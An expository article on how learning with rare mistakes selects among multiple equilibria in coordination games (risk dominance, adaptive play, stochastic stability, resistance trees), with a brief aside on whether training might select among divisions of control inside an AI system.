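# Stochastic stability: how learning and rare mistakes select among multiple equilibria, and whether training does the same inside an AI system

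## Coordination games and the problem of many equilibria

In a coordination game, each participant does best by matching what the others do. Drivers choosing which side of the road to keep to are in such a game, and so are firms choosing between rival technical standards. These games have several stable outcomes, and game theory (the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide) does not by itself settle which one people will end up with. Stochastic stability, an answer from the early 1990s, picks out the outcome at which a population of learners spends nearly all of its time in the long run, provided that the learners make mistakes, but very rarely. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, published versions of it in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

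### One game, two stable outcomes

A game, in the technical sense, consists of some players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Take two players who choose between actions A and B at the same moment, neither seeing the other's choice. The game is symmetric, so one table gives the payoffs of both:

| Own action | The other plays A | The other plays B |
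|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

Rousseau described hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone, or can catch a stag together so long as nobody leaves the hunt, and game theorists call any game of this shape a stag hunt. Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, moves it to a workplace. The workers in a team choose high or low effort, and the least effort that anyone makes fixes the output of all. If everybody works hard, each gets output worth 7 and bears a cost of 2, which leaves 5. If everybody takes it easy, each gets 3 at no cost. For the worker who tries hard while others do not, Mailath gives a payoff of 0. (Taken literally, his production story gives 3 − 2 = 1. This sounds like a quibble, but the choice of 0 or 1 changes the analysis, for a reason that comes up below.)

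A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the other player chooses A, the best reply is A, which gives 5 while B gives 3. If the other player chooses B, the best reply is B, which gives 3 while A gives 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone is playing a best reply to everyone else, so nobody gains by switching alone. The equilibrium is strict if each player's action is the *only* best reply, so that anyone who switches alone loses. Both matched outcomes in the table are strict equilibria, since a player who switches alone loses 2 from (A, A) and 3 from (B, B). The mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, because either player would do better by switching.

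Because the equilibria are strict, each player's action remains the best choice even with a little doubt about what the other will do. If a player thinks the other will choose A with probability *p*, the expected payoff from A is 5*p*, while the payoff from B is always 3. A is therefore better only if 5*p* > 3, or *p* > 0.6. A player who expects A should still choose it if the chance of being wrong is below 0.4, and for a player who expects B the limit is 0.6. When *p* is exactly 0.6, the player is indifferent, which gives a third Nash equilibrium in which both players randomise and choose A with that probability. This equilibrium is not strict, and the slightest change in belief makes one action better than the other. It matters mainly because it separates beliefs that favour A from beliefs that favour B.

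### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Of the two strict equilibria, (A, A) gives both players the higher payoff, a property that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called payoff dominance in their 1988 book on how to choose between equilibria. But B is safer for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Such a player might treat the other's two actions as equally likely, in which case A is worth 2.5 on average and B is worth 3. In a symmetric game with two actions, the action that does better against even odds is called risk-dominant, so B is risk-dominant here.

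When the two players have different payoffs, the even-odds test may favor A for one and B for the other. Harsanyi and Selten's general test uses deviation losses, the amount each player loses by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. The product is 2 × 2 = 4 at (A, A) and 3 × 3 = 9 at (B, B), so (B, B) is risk-dominant. Van Damme (2002) shows in *Strategic Equilibrium* that the threshold is a player's loss at (B, B) divided by the sum of that player's losses at the two equilibria, which is again 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. He also gives a geometric version, using a square whose sides are the two players' probabilities of choosing A. The region where A is the best reply for both players has area 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the region where B is the best reply for both has area 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

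The quibble about Mailath's workers matters here because B's advantage in this example depends entirely on how badly a lone A player does. If the lone hard worker got 1, a player who left (B, B) would lose 2, the two products would both be 4, and neither equilibrium would risk-dominate the other.

Harsanyi and Selten derived the product rule from four axioms, one of which requires that two games with the same best replies get the same verdict. Subtracting 3 from whatever a player receives when the other plays A cannot change which reply is best, because a player has no control over the other's action. The payoffs become 2 for matching on A, 3 for matching on B and 0 for any mismatch. Risk dominance selects B in both games, whereas payoff dominance selects A in the original and B in the new one. People who attend only to which action currently does better would therefore behave identically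 in both games, and their behaviour would not reflect that everyone is richer at A in the original.

### Why reasoning leaves the choice open

Nash defended his concept by supposing that a game has a single rational prediction and that the players know it. The prediction must then be an equilibrium, because otherwise some player would depart from it. Van Damme points out that this argument assumes a theory that selects one outcome in every game. Game theorists have proposed many tests stricter than Nash's, partly to rule out equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. These tests don't help choose among several strict equilibria, because a strict equilibrium passes every test that van Damme surveys.

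The players also can't settle on an equilibrium by reasoning alone. One of them should choose A if she is more than 60% confident that the other will. Whether he will depends on how confident he is that she will choose A, which depends on what he thinks she believes about him. The same question recurs at every step, and expecting A is consistent throughout, as is expecting B.

Players might be able to coordinate by talking first, but Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk cannot create trust where there was none. His point is easy to see in a variant of the game that van Damme uses, where a player who chooses B gets 3 if the other chooses A and only 2 if the other chooses B. Someone who intends to play B still wants the other to play A, and so will promise A whether or not the promise is honest. The other player therefore learns nothing from it. The objection is weaker in the running example,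 where a player who chooses B gets 3 either way and has no motive to mislead or to be truthful. Mailath thinks it clear that a small team in his stag hunt would agree on high effort. He has doubts about cases such as an employer and an employee who would each gain from a deal but want different wages. Their conversation is itself a bargaining game with more than one equilibrium, so they still face the problem of choosing among equilibria.

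Thomas Schelling's focal points are another candidate. If a game has an obvious way to play it, everyone will expect everyone else to play it that way. Harsanyi and Selten in effect treated the higher payoff as the obvious choice. They put payoff dominance first when their two criteria conflict, arguing that rational players can rely on each other's collective rationality, and so would select A. Van Damme reasonably finds their arguments "not fully convincing". A player who fears a payoff of 0 may find the guaranteed 3 just as obvious.

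One line of pure reasoning does select B as the equilibrium choice. Van Damme and Hans Carlsson studied players who see the payoffs with a small error. In the running example, this means replacing the safe payoff of 3 with a number *x* that each player observes slightly wrongly. If *x* is below 0, A is better whatever the other player does, and if *x* is above 5, B is. A player who sees a number just above 0 knows that the other may well have seen one below 0 and be sure to play A, which makes A the better choice for her too. The same reasoning then extends to slightly higher numbers, step by step, and a matching argument for B works downwards from 5. The two arguments meet at *x* = 5 × ½ = 2.5, where a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B is indifferent. Since 3 is above 2.5, both play B. This result depends on a particular kind of uncertainty about the payoffs,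 so it doesn't help players who know the table exactly.

All these proposals try to explain where players' expectations of one another come from. The payoff table does not supply these expectations, so a theory of selection has to add a process that generates them. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the process is mental, with players starting from tentative beliefs and adjusting their plans until plans and beliefs agree. Mailath prefers learning, which he judges the least problematic justification for equilibrium. People play the same game, or similar ones, many times, see what others did and which actions worked well, and take those actions more often. Past play then guides expectations as a focal point would, so drivers, for example, don't have to deduce that red means stop.

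Mailath acknowledges that the learners in these models are naive. They behave as though the world were stationary, even while they are all changing it, and they ignore how their own conduct affects what others will do later. He considers that a fair simplification for large populations but a doubtful one for small groups, whose members would surely notice their influence on each other.

### Conventions, states and Markov chains

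A convention is an equilibrium that a population keeps playing because everyone expects everyone else to play it. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, gives nearly the same definition and uses the Australian railways as one example. New South Wales and Victoria used different gauges until late in the twentieth century, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch on the way. Either gauge would have worked, and the problem was having two. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, describes the function of a norm as coordinating people's expectations when there are several equilibria.

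The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book lies behind much of this work, defined convention more strictly. Under his definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, people who follow a convention must also prefer that everyone else follow it. Seumas Miller pointed out that this rules out hunting hares in the stag hunt, because a hare hunter does not mind what the others hunt. Miller accepted that result but objected to another of Lewis's clauses, which requires every convention to have an alternative that could itself be a convention. With hare hunting ruled out, stag hunting has no such alternative, so it cannot count either, though intuitively it could be a convention. In the running example, B fails Lewis's test for the same reason as hare hunting, since its payoff is 3 whoever else plays it, and A then fails because it has no alternative that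 qualifies. A theory of selection between A and B needs the economists' broader definition, which covers both.

To follow a population towards a convention, we describe it at each moment by its state. In the running example with ten people, the state can be the number who currently play A, from 0 to 10. A Markov chain is a set of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to each other one in the next period. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the process got there. The chain's long-run distribution gives the share of time the process spends in each state over a very long stretch.

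Yildiz's lecture slides, *Learning*, build a chain from the smallest possible population, two players who each reply to what the other did last. His payoffs differ from those in the running example, but the best replies are the same, so the chain is too. The four states are AA, AB, BA and BB. A pair at AA or BB stays there forever. A pair at AB moves to BA, because each player copies the other, then back to AB, and so on forever. Where the pair spends its time therefore depends entirely on where it starts.

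If each player now makes a mistake with some small probability, say 0.1, a pair at AA stays there with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, moves to each of the mismatched states with probability 0.09, and jumps to BB with probability 0.01. Every state can now lead to every other, so there is a single long-run distribution, the same from any starting point. Here, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each state. We can check this for AA. The probabilities of entering it from AA, AB, BA and BB are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 1, so if each state has probability 1/4 in one period, AA has probability 1/4 in the next.

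The mistakes have removed the influence of the starting point, but they have not selected an equilibrium, and the payoffs of 5 and 3 do not affect the result. With only one opponent, a single mistake changes that opponent's best reply, whichever equilibrium the pair was at. In a larger population the threshold of 0.6 matters, because one convention takes more simultaneous mistakes to dislodge than the other. Young, and Mailath and colleagues, built their results on this asymmetry.

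The players so far have been people or firms, but they can also be parts of a single system. A composite agent is a system that acts as one but that a modeller treats as several parts with different aims, which bargain or take turns. A coalition government that issues one budget is an example, and some arguments about AI systems suppose that a trained network could be another. The parts might divide control in many ways, and each division could be stable in the sense that no part would gain by departing from it alone. This raises the question of whether anything selects one division over the others. There may also be only a few parts, and Mailath trusts models of naive learning least when there are few players.

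## Why the starting point decides when learners make no mistakes

Learning gives people expectations about each other, but it doesn't in general favour one convention over another. Three standard learning rules show this in the running example, where A yields 5 against A and 0 against B, while B always yields 3. Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, and let *p* be the share who currently play A.

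### Three learning rules

The simplest rule is best-reply dynamics, in which everyone plays the best reply to what the population did last period. Everyone therefore chooses A next period if *p* is above the threshold of 0.6, and B if it is below. In a population that starts at 0.61, everyone plays A one period later, and in one that starts at 0.59, everyone plays B.

In *Population Games*, Blume (1995) has people revise their choices one at a time, at random moments. The large population still ends up in the same place. When the share playing A is 0.61, anyone who revises picks A, which moves the share further from the threshold. Timing matters more for a mismatched pair. If both players always revise at once, they swap actions forever, as in Yildiz's chain. If only one revises, that player switches to the other's action and they match immediately.

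In fictitious play, players respond to the whole past instead of just the last period. Each player works out the share of past periods in which the other chose A, and plays A if that share is above 0.6. Suppose each of two players chose A in seven of the first ten periods. Both now play A, so the shares rise to 8/11, then 9/12, and keep rising towards 1. If each had chosen A only five times, both would play B and the shares would fall towards 0.

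Play takes slightly longer to settle when the two players' records favor different actions. Suppose Ann has seen Bob play A in seven of ten periods, while Bob has seen Ann play it in five. Ann plays A and Bob plays B for two periods. Each has then seen seven A's in twelve periods, a share of 0.58, and both play B from then on. One new observation moves an average over *t* periods by at most 1/(*t* + 1), so players with a long history change their minds very slowly, which causes trouble in larger games.

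The third rule, the replicator equation, describes a population in which better-paid actions spread, whether by imitation or by reproduction. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025), in *Disc Game Dynamics*, call it the most widely used model in evolutionary game theory. The share playing A grows in proportion to A's payoff minus the average payoff in the population. A pays 5*p* and the average is 5*p*² + 3(1 − *p*), so the difference is (1 − *p*)(5*p* − 3), and the equation is

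d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(5*p* − 3).

As long as both actions are in use, the share rises when 5*p* − 3 is positive and falls when it is negative. At *p* = 0.7 it rises at a rate of 0.105, and at 0.5 it falls at a rate of 0.125. Near the threshold of 0.6 it changes slowly, rising at a rate of only 0.012 at *p* = 0.61. Only the gap between the two payoffs matters, so subtracting 3 from whatever a player gets against A changes neither the equation nor risk dominance.

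### Basins of attraction

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which learning without mistakes leads to it. Under best-reply dynamics or the replicator equation, A's basin is every starting share of the population playing A above 0.6, and B's is every share below. If we pick the starting share uniformly at random, the population ends at B with probability 0.6. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action always has the larger basin because it is, by definition, the best reply when half the population plays each action.

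But a larger basin is an advantage only on average, and the size of the advantage depends on what determines where populations start. If 100 people each toss a fair coin to choose their first action, the chance that more than 60 choose A is under 2%, so B is nearly certain. But if they have all just come from a team where everybody worked hard, they start in A's basin and stay there, even though B's basin is larger.

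The threshold of 0.6 also depends on people knowing what the whole population is doing. Suppose instead that each person looks at two others. If one plays A and the other plays B, the share playing A is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so a person plays A only if both of the others do. In a large population where everyone revises at once, a share of *p* then becomes *p*². Starting from 0.9, the share goes to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03, so B takes over even though 90% of people started with A. In *Almost Global Convergence to p-Dominant Equilibrium*, Sandholm (2000) proves a general version for people who sample *k* others. If an action is a best reply whenever at least a fraction 1/*k* of the others play it, and some positive fraction of the population plays it at the start, a large enough population almost certainly ends up with everyone playing it.

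So learning without mistakes can select an equilibrium, at least when people's samples are very small. The effect depends on the sample size. With samples of three, two A's are enough to make A the best reply, and the two basins become exactly equal.

### Adaptive play without mistakes

Young based his 1993 theory on a rule called adaptive play, in which people sample from a record of the last *m* rounds instead of from the present population. In each new round, one person fills each role in the game, draws *k* rounds at random from the record, and plays a best reply to what people in the other role did in those rounds. The two people draw separately, so they may see different rounds. The new round then replaces the oldest one in the record.

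A record of *m* rounds of (A, A) can never change, because every sample from it contains only A's. The same is true of *m* rounds of (B, B). Young defines a convention as such an absorbing state, one that the process cannot leave. Leaving it becomes possible only when he adds mistakes.

An example with *m* = 4 and *k* = 2 shows how the early record matters. If each role has played A in three of the last four rounds, three of the six possible samples of two rounds contain only A's, so each player picks A with probability ½. The next round is then (A, A) with probability ¼, (B, B) with probability ¼, and a mismatch otherwise. If each role has played A in only two of the four rounds, one sample in six leads to A, and the probabilities become 1/36 for (A, A) and 25/36 for (B, B). If each has played A only once, no sample of two can be all A's, so everyone plays B from then on.

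The initial record therefore determines how likely each convention is, and in some cases which one emerges. Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, draws the same conclusion for a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs, where more stag hunting in the initial record raises the probability that it becomes the convention. When the initial record leaves the outcome open, chance in the early samples decides it, so two societies with the same record can reach different conventions and keep them. This sensitivity to the starting point and to chance is called path dependence, and researchers also look for it in neural networks that they train more than once.

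Young proved that adaptive play reaches some convention with probability one if the game is weakly acyclic and players sample a small enough part of the record. A game can be drawn as a graph with a point for every combination of actions and an arrow from one point to another wherever a single player could switch to a best reply. The game is weakly acyclic if, from every point, some path of arrows leads to a strict equilibrium, where the arrows stop. The running example is weakly acyclic because arrows lead from (A, B) to both (A, A) and (B, B). *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) gives *k* ≤ *m*/2 as a small enough sample in coordination games.

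The proof uses the fact that, from any record, the players can by chance draw a sequence of samples that leads to a convention. Because there are only finitely many possible records, there is a number of rounds *M* and a probability *c* > 0 such that, whatever the record, the players reach a convention within *M* rounds with probability at least *c*. The chance that they still haven't reached one after *r* stretches of *M* rounds is at most (1 − *c*)^*r*, which shrinks to zero as *r* grows.

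The samples must be incomplete because players who see the entire record can fail to coordinate forever. In Bokrantz's example, two people each choose whether to yield. If exactly one yields, that person gets 1 and the other gets √2, and otherwise both get 0. Suppose that both see the entire record and that they have made the same choice as each other in every round so far. Their histories are identical, so they make the same choice again in every later round. (The √2 prevents ties. A player is indifferent only when the share of rounds in which the other didn't yield is √2/(1 + √2), about 0.586, and no count of rounds can produce this share because it is irrational.) With incomplete samples, the two will sooner or later see different rounds, and one will yield while the other doesn't.

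This game also shows that "convergence" can mean different things. Under fictitious play from the same start, each player's average play approaches the equilibrium in which both randomise, yet both players get 0 in every round. *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls convergence weak when only the averages approach an equilibrium, and strong when the players' current strategies do.

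### Games in which learning never settles

In larger games, even the averages may fail to converge. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963) gives the classic example. Each of two players picks a number from 1 to 3. The first most wants to match the second, and the second most wants to be one below the first, with 3 counting as one below 1. If the first player is at 1, the second moves to 3, the first follows to 3, the second moves to 2, and so on. The only equilibrium has both players choosing all three numbers with equal probability. Under fictitious play, the averages circle this equilibrium but stay a finite distance away, because each run of repeated choices has to outweigh a longer past before anyone switches, so the runs keep getting longer.

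Shapley's players want different things, but Foster and Young show that fictitious play can fail even when everybody wants to coordinate. In their first example, two groups of academics announce positions on doctrine. There are three main doctrines, each in two variants, and both groups would like to agree on everything. Once they pick the same doctrine in different variants, each group tries to agree by adopting what the other said last time, so they swap positions and disagree again. The first three of these disagreements last 2, 14 and 74 periods, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before. Foster and Young concede that this example is delicate, because one accidental agreement would end the disagreements for good. They therefore give a more robust example, in which a couple on a merry-go-round would most like to ride side by side but chase each other around the circle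 forever.

Foster and Young argue that fictitious play has too little randomness for players to escape an unproductive pattern, and gives too much weight to the distant past. Adaptive play corrects both faults, because players sample the record at random and old rounds drop out of it. They conjecture that a rule needs both features to reach a coordination equilibrium with probability one in every coordination game.

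Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, trace the difficulty to what players know. They call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on that player's own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Best-reply dynamics, fictitious play and the replicator equation are all uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell study rules written as smooth differential equations, so time is continuous and nothing is random, and they require the equilibrium to attract nearby play robustly (all the eigenvalues of the linearised system must have negative real parts). They prove that no uncoupled rule of this kind reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

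One of their proofs uses three players arranged in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, everyone randomises evenly. Suppose that some uncoupled rule always led to equilibrium. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the new equilibrium has player 1 randomising a little unevenly, because player 3 is trying to differ from player 1. The others still randomise evenly. Under the rule, player 1 must stay still at this new point. But player 1's adjustment cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 would also stay still at that point in the original game, where it is not an equilibrium. So near the original equilibrium, player 1 does nothing to correct their own deviation. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. Stability requires these three self-corrections to have a negative sum, but all three are zero.

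The theorem rules out a universal rule, but Hart and Mas-Colell note that some uncoupled rules always reach equilibrium in particular families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Knowing the family can supply the information that an uncoupled player lacks. In a zero-sum game, for example, you can work out your opponent's payoffs from your own. Not every rule succeeds even in zero-sum games. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that populations under the replicator equation circle a fully mixed equilibrium. Other uncoupled rules keep play close to Nash equilibrium most of the time, but brief departures keep recurring. Others lead to correlated equilibrium, a looser concept in which players may condition their actions on a shared signal.

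Whether players reach an equilibrium also depends on randomness and memory. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium, one where nobody randomises, in every game that has one. Recalling only one period does not guarantee this, but the failures come from exceptional games. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, counted all the ways players could rank a game's outcomes without ties, keeping the games that have a pure equilibrium. They studied best-reply dynamics with some inertia, so that players don't all switch at once. The share of these games in which the dynamics fail to reach a pure equilibrium shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

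With only two players, however, the share of games that are weakly acyclic falls to zero as the number of actions grows, so most large two-player games have starting points from which no sequence of best replies leads to a pure equilibrium. Coordination games are an exception, because a single best reply turns any mismatch into a match.

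## Rare mistakes and the convention that survives them

Without mistakes, a population that reaches a convention never leaves it. Before 1990, theorists had two standard ways to describe this stability, and neither rules out A or B in the running example. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that a few mutants can't displace, because they earn less than the rest and dwindle. If 1% of a large population plays B and the rest play A, the A players earn 4.95 on average and the B players earn 3. If 1% plays A instead, the A players earn 0.05 on average and the B players still earn 3. So both actions are evolutionarily stable. Both conventions are also attractors, meaning that learning returns the population to them after any small disturbance.

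Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, objected that evolutionary stability does not cover a system under continual random shocks. A population that recovers from every small shock can still, very rarely, suffer enough of them close together to move into the other basin. They therefore called a state stochastically stable if the share of time the system spends there in the long run stays above zero as shocks become vanishingly rare. Blume notes that the shocks in their model hit the population as a whole. The 1993 models put the randomness into individual choices instead, so we can measure how fragile a convention is by counting how many people have to make mistakes to overturn it.

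### Two models from 1993

In the model of Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), a finite population plays a symmetric game, and more players adopt whichever action currently has the higher payoff. In the simplest version, everyone switches at once to the best reply to last period's play. Each player may also mutate in any period, adopting an action regardless of its payoff. Mailath and colleagues emphasise that the mutations never stop, whereas the test for an evolutionarily stable strategy considers a single invasion.

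Young adds mistakes to adaptive play. With probability ε, a person now ignores the sampled rounds and picks an action at random.

| | Mailath and colleagues | Young |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The whole population, every period | One person per role, from a large population |
| What they observe | What everyone did last period | *k* rounds from the last *m* |
| What the state records | How many people play each action | The last *m* rounds, in order |

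The two models differ in how mistakes add up. If everyone replies to last period's play, the mistakes that overturn a convention have to happen in the same period, because the next round of best replies erases any smaller number. In adaptive play, they can happen one after another, because they stay in the record for a while. Suppose people sample 11 rounds from a record at least twice that long, in which every round is (B, B), and people in one role then mistakenly play A seven rounds in a row. Someone in the other role may draw a sample that includes all seven. A's share of that sample is 7/11, above the threshold of 0.6, so that person plays A, and a lucky string of such samples can turn the whole record to A without another mistake. Leaving a record of (A, A) takes only five mistaken B's, because they bring A's share of a sample down to 6/11, below the threshold.

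Neither model depends on a particular explanation of why people make mistakes. Blume lists experimentation, changing tastes and unmodeled limits on people's reasoning as possible reasons. But the counts in this section assume that every mistake is equally likely, however much it lowers the payoff of the person who makes it. Different assumptions about mistakes can change which convention survives.

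### The running example with twelve players

Twelve players all see what the whole group did last period. Each plays the best reply to it, except that with probability ε, independently of the others, a player mistakenly plays the other action. A is the best reply if at least eight people played it, since 8/12 is above 0.6 and 7/12 is below. (The mistake counts are the same if each player looks only at the other eleven.) The A side is the set of states with eight or more A's, and the B side is the rest.

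On the B side everyone intends B, so moving to the A side takes at least eight simultaneous mistakes. Moving back takes only five, because everyone on the A side intends A and five mistakes leave seven A's, one too few to stay there.

As in the two-player chain, the long-run distribution is the same wherever the population starts, for any ε between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is at most one half, and take two independent copies of the population, one starting at all A and the other at all B. Whatever a copy did last period, each of its players chooses B next with probability at least ε, so all 12 do so with probability at least ε¹². Both copies are therefore at all B together with probability at least ε²⁴ in every period. Once they are in the same state, their futures have the same probabilities. The chance that they still haven't met after *t* periods is at most (1 − ε²⁴)^*t*. This bound falls extremely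 slowly, but it approaches zero, so the influence of the starting point does too.

To find the long-run shares, let *q*(B→A) be the probability of crossing from the B side to the A side in one period, and *q*(A→B) the probability of crossing the other way. Over a long stretch, the population must cross equally often in each direction, so

(share on A side) × *q*(A→B) = (share on B side) × *q*(B→A).

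At ε = 0.1, the chance of eight or more mistakes among 12 players is about 0.00034%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.43%. The population therefore spends about 0.08% of its time on the A side, or roughly one period in 1,270.

| Mistake probability ε | Long-run share of time on the A side |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79% |
| 0.1 | 0.079% |
| 0.05 | 0.0088% |
| 0.01 | 0.000064% |

There are 495 ways to choose which eight players slip and 792 ways to choose which five do. For small ε, the ratio of time on the A side to time on the B side is therefore close to 495ε⁸/(792ε⁵), or 0.625ε³. The exponent 3 is the difference between the two mistake counts. The counts 495 and 792 affect the shares at any given ε, but the ε³ factor drives the ratio to zero as ε shrinks, whatever the constants are. B is therefore stochastically stable and A is not, even though everyone earns more at A.

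At ε = 0 the process has many possible long-run distributions, including all A, all B and any mixture of the two. When ε is positive there is only one, and as ε shrinks towards zero it approaches one member of this family, here all B. Blume states that such a limit exists whenever the choice probabilities vary continuously with ε. His argument proves the slightly weaker claim that any limit must be a long-run distribution of the process without mistakes. It does not exclude contrived mistake rates that oscillate as they shrink, so that the advantage keeps switching between A and B. This cannot happen if all mistakes have the same probability ε, because each long-run share is then a ratio of two polynomials in ε, and such a ratio must converge as ε shrinks if it always lies between 0 and 1.

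The result also holds when people revise one at a time. In Blume's model, the number of A players changes by at most one at each revision, so the population leaves B when eight mistakes accumulate before enough people correct theirs. Balancing the flow between each pair of neighbouring states gives the long-run distribution. If a person who revises picks the worse action with probability ε, the share of time at all A divided by the share at all B is exactly (ε/(1 − ε))³. At ε = 0.1 that is 1/729. This ratio differs from the earlier one, but the exponent is again 8 − 5 = 3.

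### What the counts prove for two-by-two games

The argument doesn't depend on having 12 players or a threshold of 0.6. If A is the best reply when more than a share *p** of *n* people play it, then leaving B takes a little over *p***n* mistakes and leaving A takes about (1 − *p**)*n*. B is risk-dominant exactly when *p** is above one half, and for large *n* it is then the harder convention to leave. Mailath and colleagues prove this for symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria. The population must be large enough that rounding doesn't matter. With three players in the running example, leaving either convention takes two mistakes, and the process spends half its time at each.

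In some games the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the higher payoff. Mailath and colleagues single out games whose two actions have the same security level, the worst payoff that an action can bring. Suppose the payoff from choosing B when the other player chooses A is 0 instead of 3, so that both actions have a worst payoff of 0. The threshold drops to 3/8, and the counts for 12 players are reversed, so it now takes five mistakes to leave B and eight to leave A. The population now spends nearly all its time at the equilibrium worth 5.

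Adaptive play, in which people reply to a handful of past rounds and sometimes make mistakes, selects the risk-dominant convention even when the two roles have different payoffs. Let α be the share of B's in a sample that makes people in the first role give up A, and β the corresponding share for the second role. Each share equals that role's deviation loss at (A, A) divided by the sum of its losses at the two equilibria, which gives 0.4 for both roles in the running example. Enough mistakes in either role can break a convention, so leaving (A, A) takes mistakes amounting to the smaller of α and β, as a share of the sample, and leaving (B, B) takes the smaller of 1 − α and 1 − β. This makes (A, A) the harder one to leave exactly when α + β > 1. Written in terms of the losses, this condition is Harsanyi and Selten's product rule, under which (A, A) is risk-dominant when the product of the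 two roles' deviation losses is larger at (A, A) than at (B, B).

### Resistances and trees

With three or more conventions, it isn't enough to ask which one is hardest to leave, because the process may reach one convention by way of another. The general theorem in Young's paper gives a method for this case:

1. List the conventions.
2. For each ordered pair of conventions, find the resistance of the transition, which is the exponent of ε in its probability. When all mistakes are equally likely, this is the smallest number of mistakes that takes the population from one to the other.
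3. For each convention, draw every tree that leads to it. A tree consists of one arrow out of each of the other conventions, arranged so that following the arrows from anywhere ends at the chosen convention.
4. Add up the resistances along each tree.
5. Find the lowest total. The convention whose tree has it is stochastically stable, and if several conventions tie, all of them are.

The method uses a formula that Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell used in their theory of randomly disturbed systems, which researchers have since applied to the noisy training of neural networks. A state's long-run probability is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it, where each tree contributes the product of the transition probabilities along its arrows. With only two sides, as among the 12 players, each side has one tree. The tree leading to A is a single arrow with probability *q*(B→A),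 and the tree leading to B is a single arrow with probability *q*(A→B), so the formula gives the same ratio as balancing the crossings did. When mistakes are rare, each product is roughly a constant times ε raised to the tree's total resistance, so the tree with the smallest total outweighs all the others.

As Bokrantz explains, Young proves that every stochastically stable state is a convention, but the proof covers only games in which learning without mistakes always reaches a convention. In other games, the list in step 1 must also include any set of states in which learners can circulate forever. Blume gives an example with three actions per player and one strict equilibrium, worth 1 to each player. The players' other two actions form a block in which payoffs range from 1 to 3 and somebody always wants to switch. If slightly more than a quarter of the people in one role make mistakes,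 the population can move from the equilibrium into the block. Leaving the block requires mistakes by at least 60% of the people in one role. The block is therefore stochastically stable, and the strict equilibrium is not.

### A third action can reverse the choice

Young showed with a three-action example that stochastic stability and risk dominance can come apart in larger games. We can see how this happens by adding an action C to the running example. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

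| Own action | The other plays A | The other plays B | The other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −6 | 8 |

The payoffs for A and B against each other haven't changed. All three matched outcomes are strict equilibria, and everyone does best at C, where each player gets 8. If we delete one action at a time and compare the two that remain, B risk-dominates A as before. It also narrowly risk-dominates C, because against an opponent equally likely to play B or C, the expected payoff is 1.5 from B and 1 from C. From these comparisons alone, we would expect B to be the convention that survives.

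Let the same 12 players reply to last period's shares, except that a player who slips now picks one of the two other actions at random. The resistances are:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 5 | 10 |
| B | 4 | – | 11 |
| C | 2 | 9 | – |

Leaving B for A took eight mistakes in the original game, and now it takes four. If four of the 12 players switch from B to C by mistake, a player choosing A expects (4 × 7)/12, or about 2.33, while a player choosing B expects (8 × 3)/12 = 2. Everyone then moves to A, although nobody switched to A by mistake. This can't happen with only two actions, because every mistake away from B is then a mistake towards A. When there are three, mistakes towards one action can lower the payoff from following a convention, and people may then move to the third action.

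With three conventions there are three trees leading to each, nine in all:

| Leading to | Trees and their total resistance |
|---|---|
| A | B→A and C→A: 4 + 2 = 6; B→C→A: 11 + 2 = 13; C→B→A: 9 + 4 = 13 |
| B | A→B and C→B: 5 + 9 = 14; A→C→B: 10 + 9 = 19; C→A→B: 2 + 5 = 7 |
| C | A→C and B→C: 10 + 11 = 21; A→B→C: 5 + 11 = 16; B→A→C: 4 + 10 = 14 |

The lowest totals are 6 for A, 7 for B and 14 for C, so A is stochastically stable, even though it neither wins the pairwise comparisons nor has the highest payoff. A's total is only one mistake lower than B's, so the share of time spent at B shrinks only in proportion to ε. At ε = 0.01, the population spends about 0.7% of its time at B, a far larger share than A had in the two-action game at the same mistake rate.

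C hardly ever appears in the long run, but including it in the list of actions determines whether A or B is selected. A modeller using risk dominance as a shortcut therefore has to know that the list is complete.

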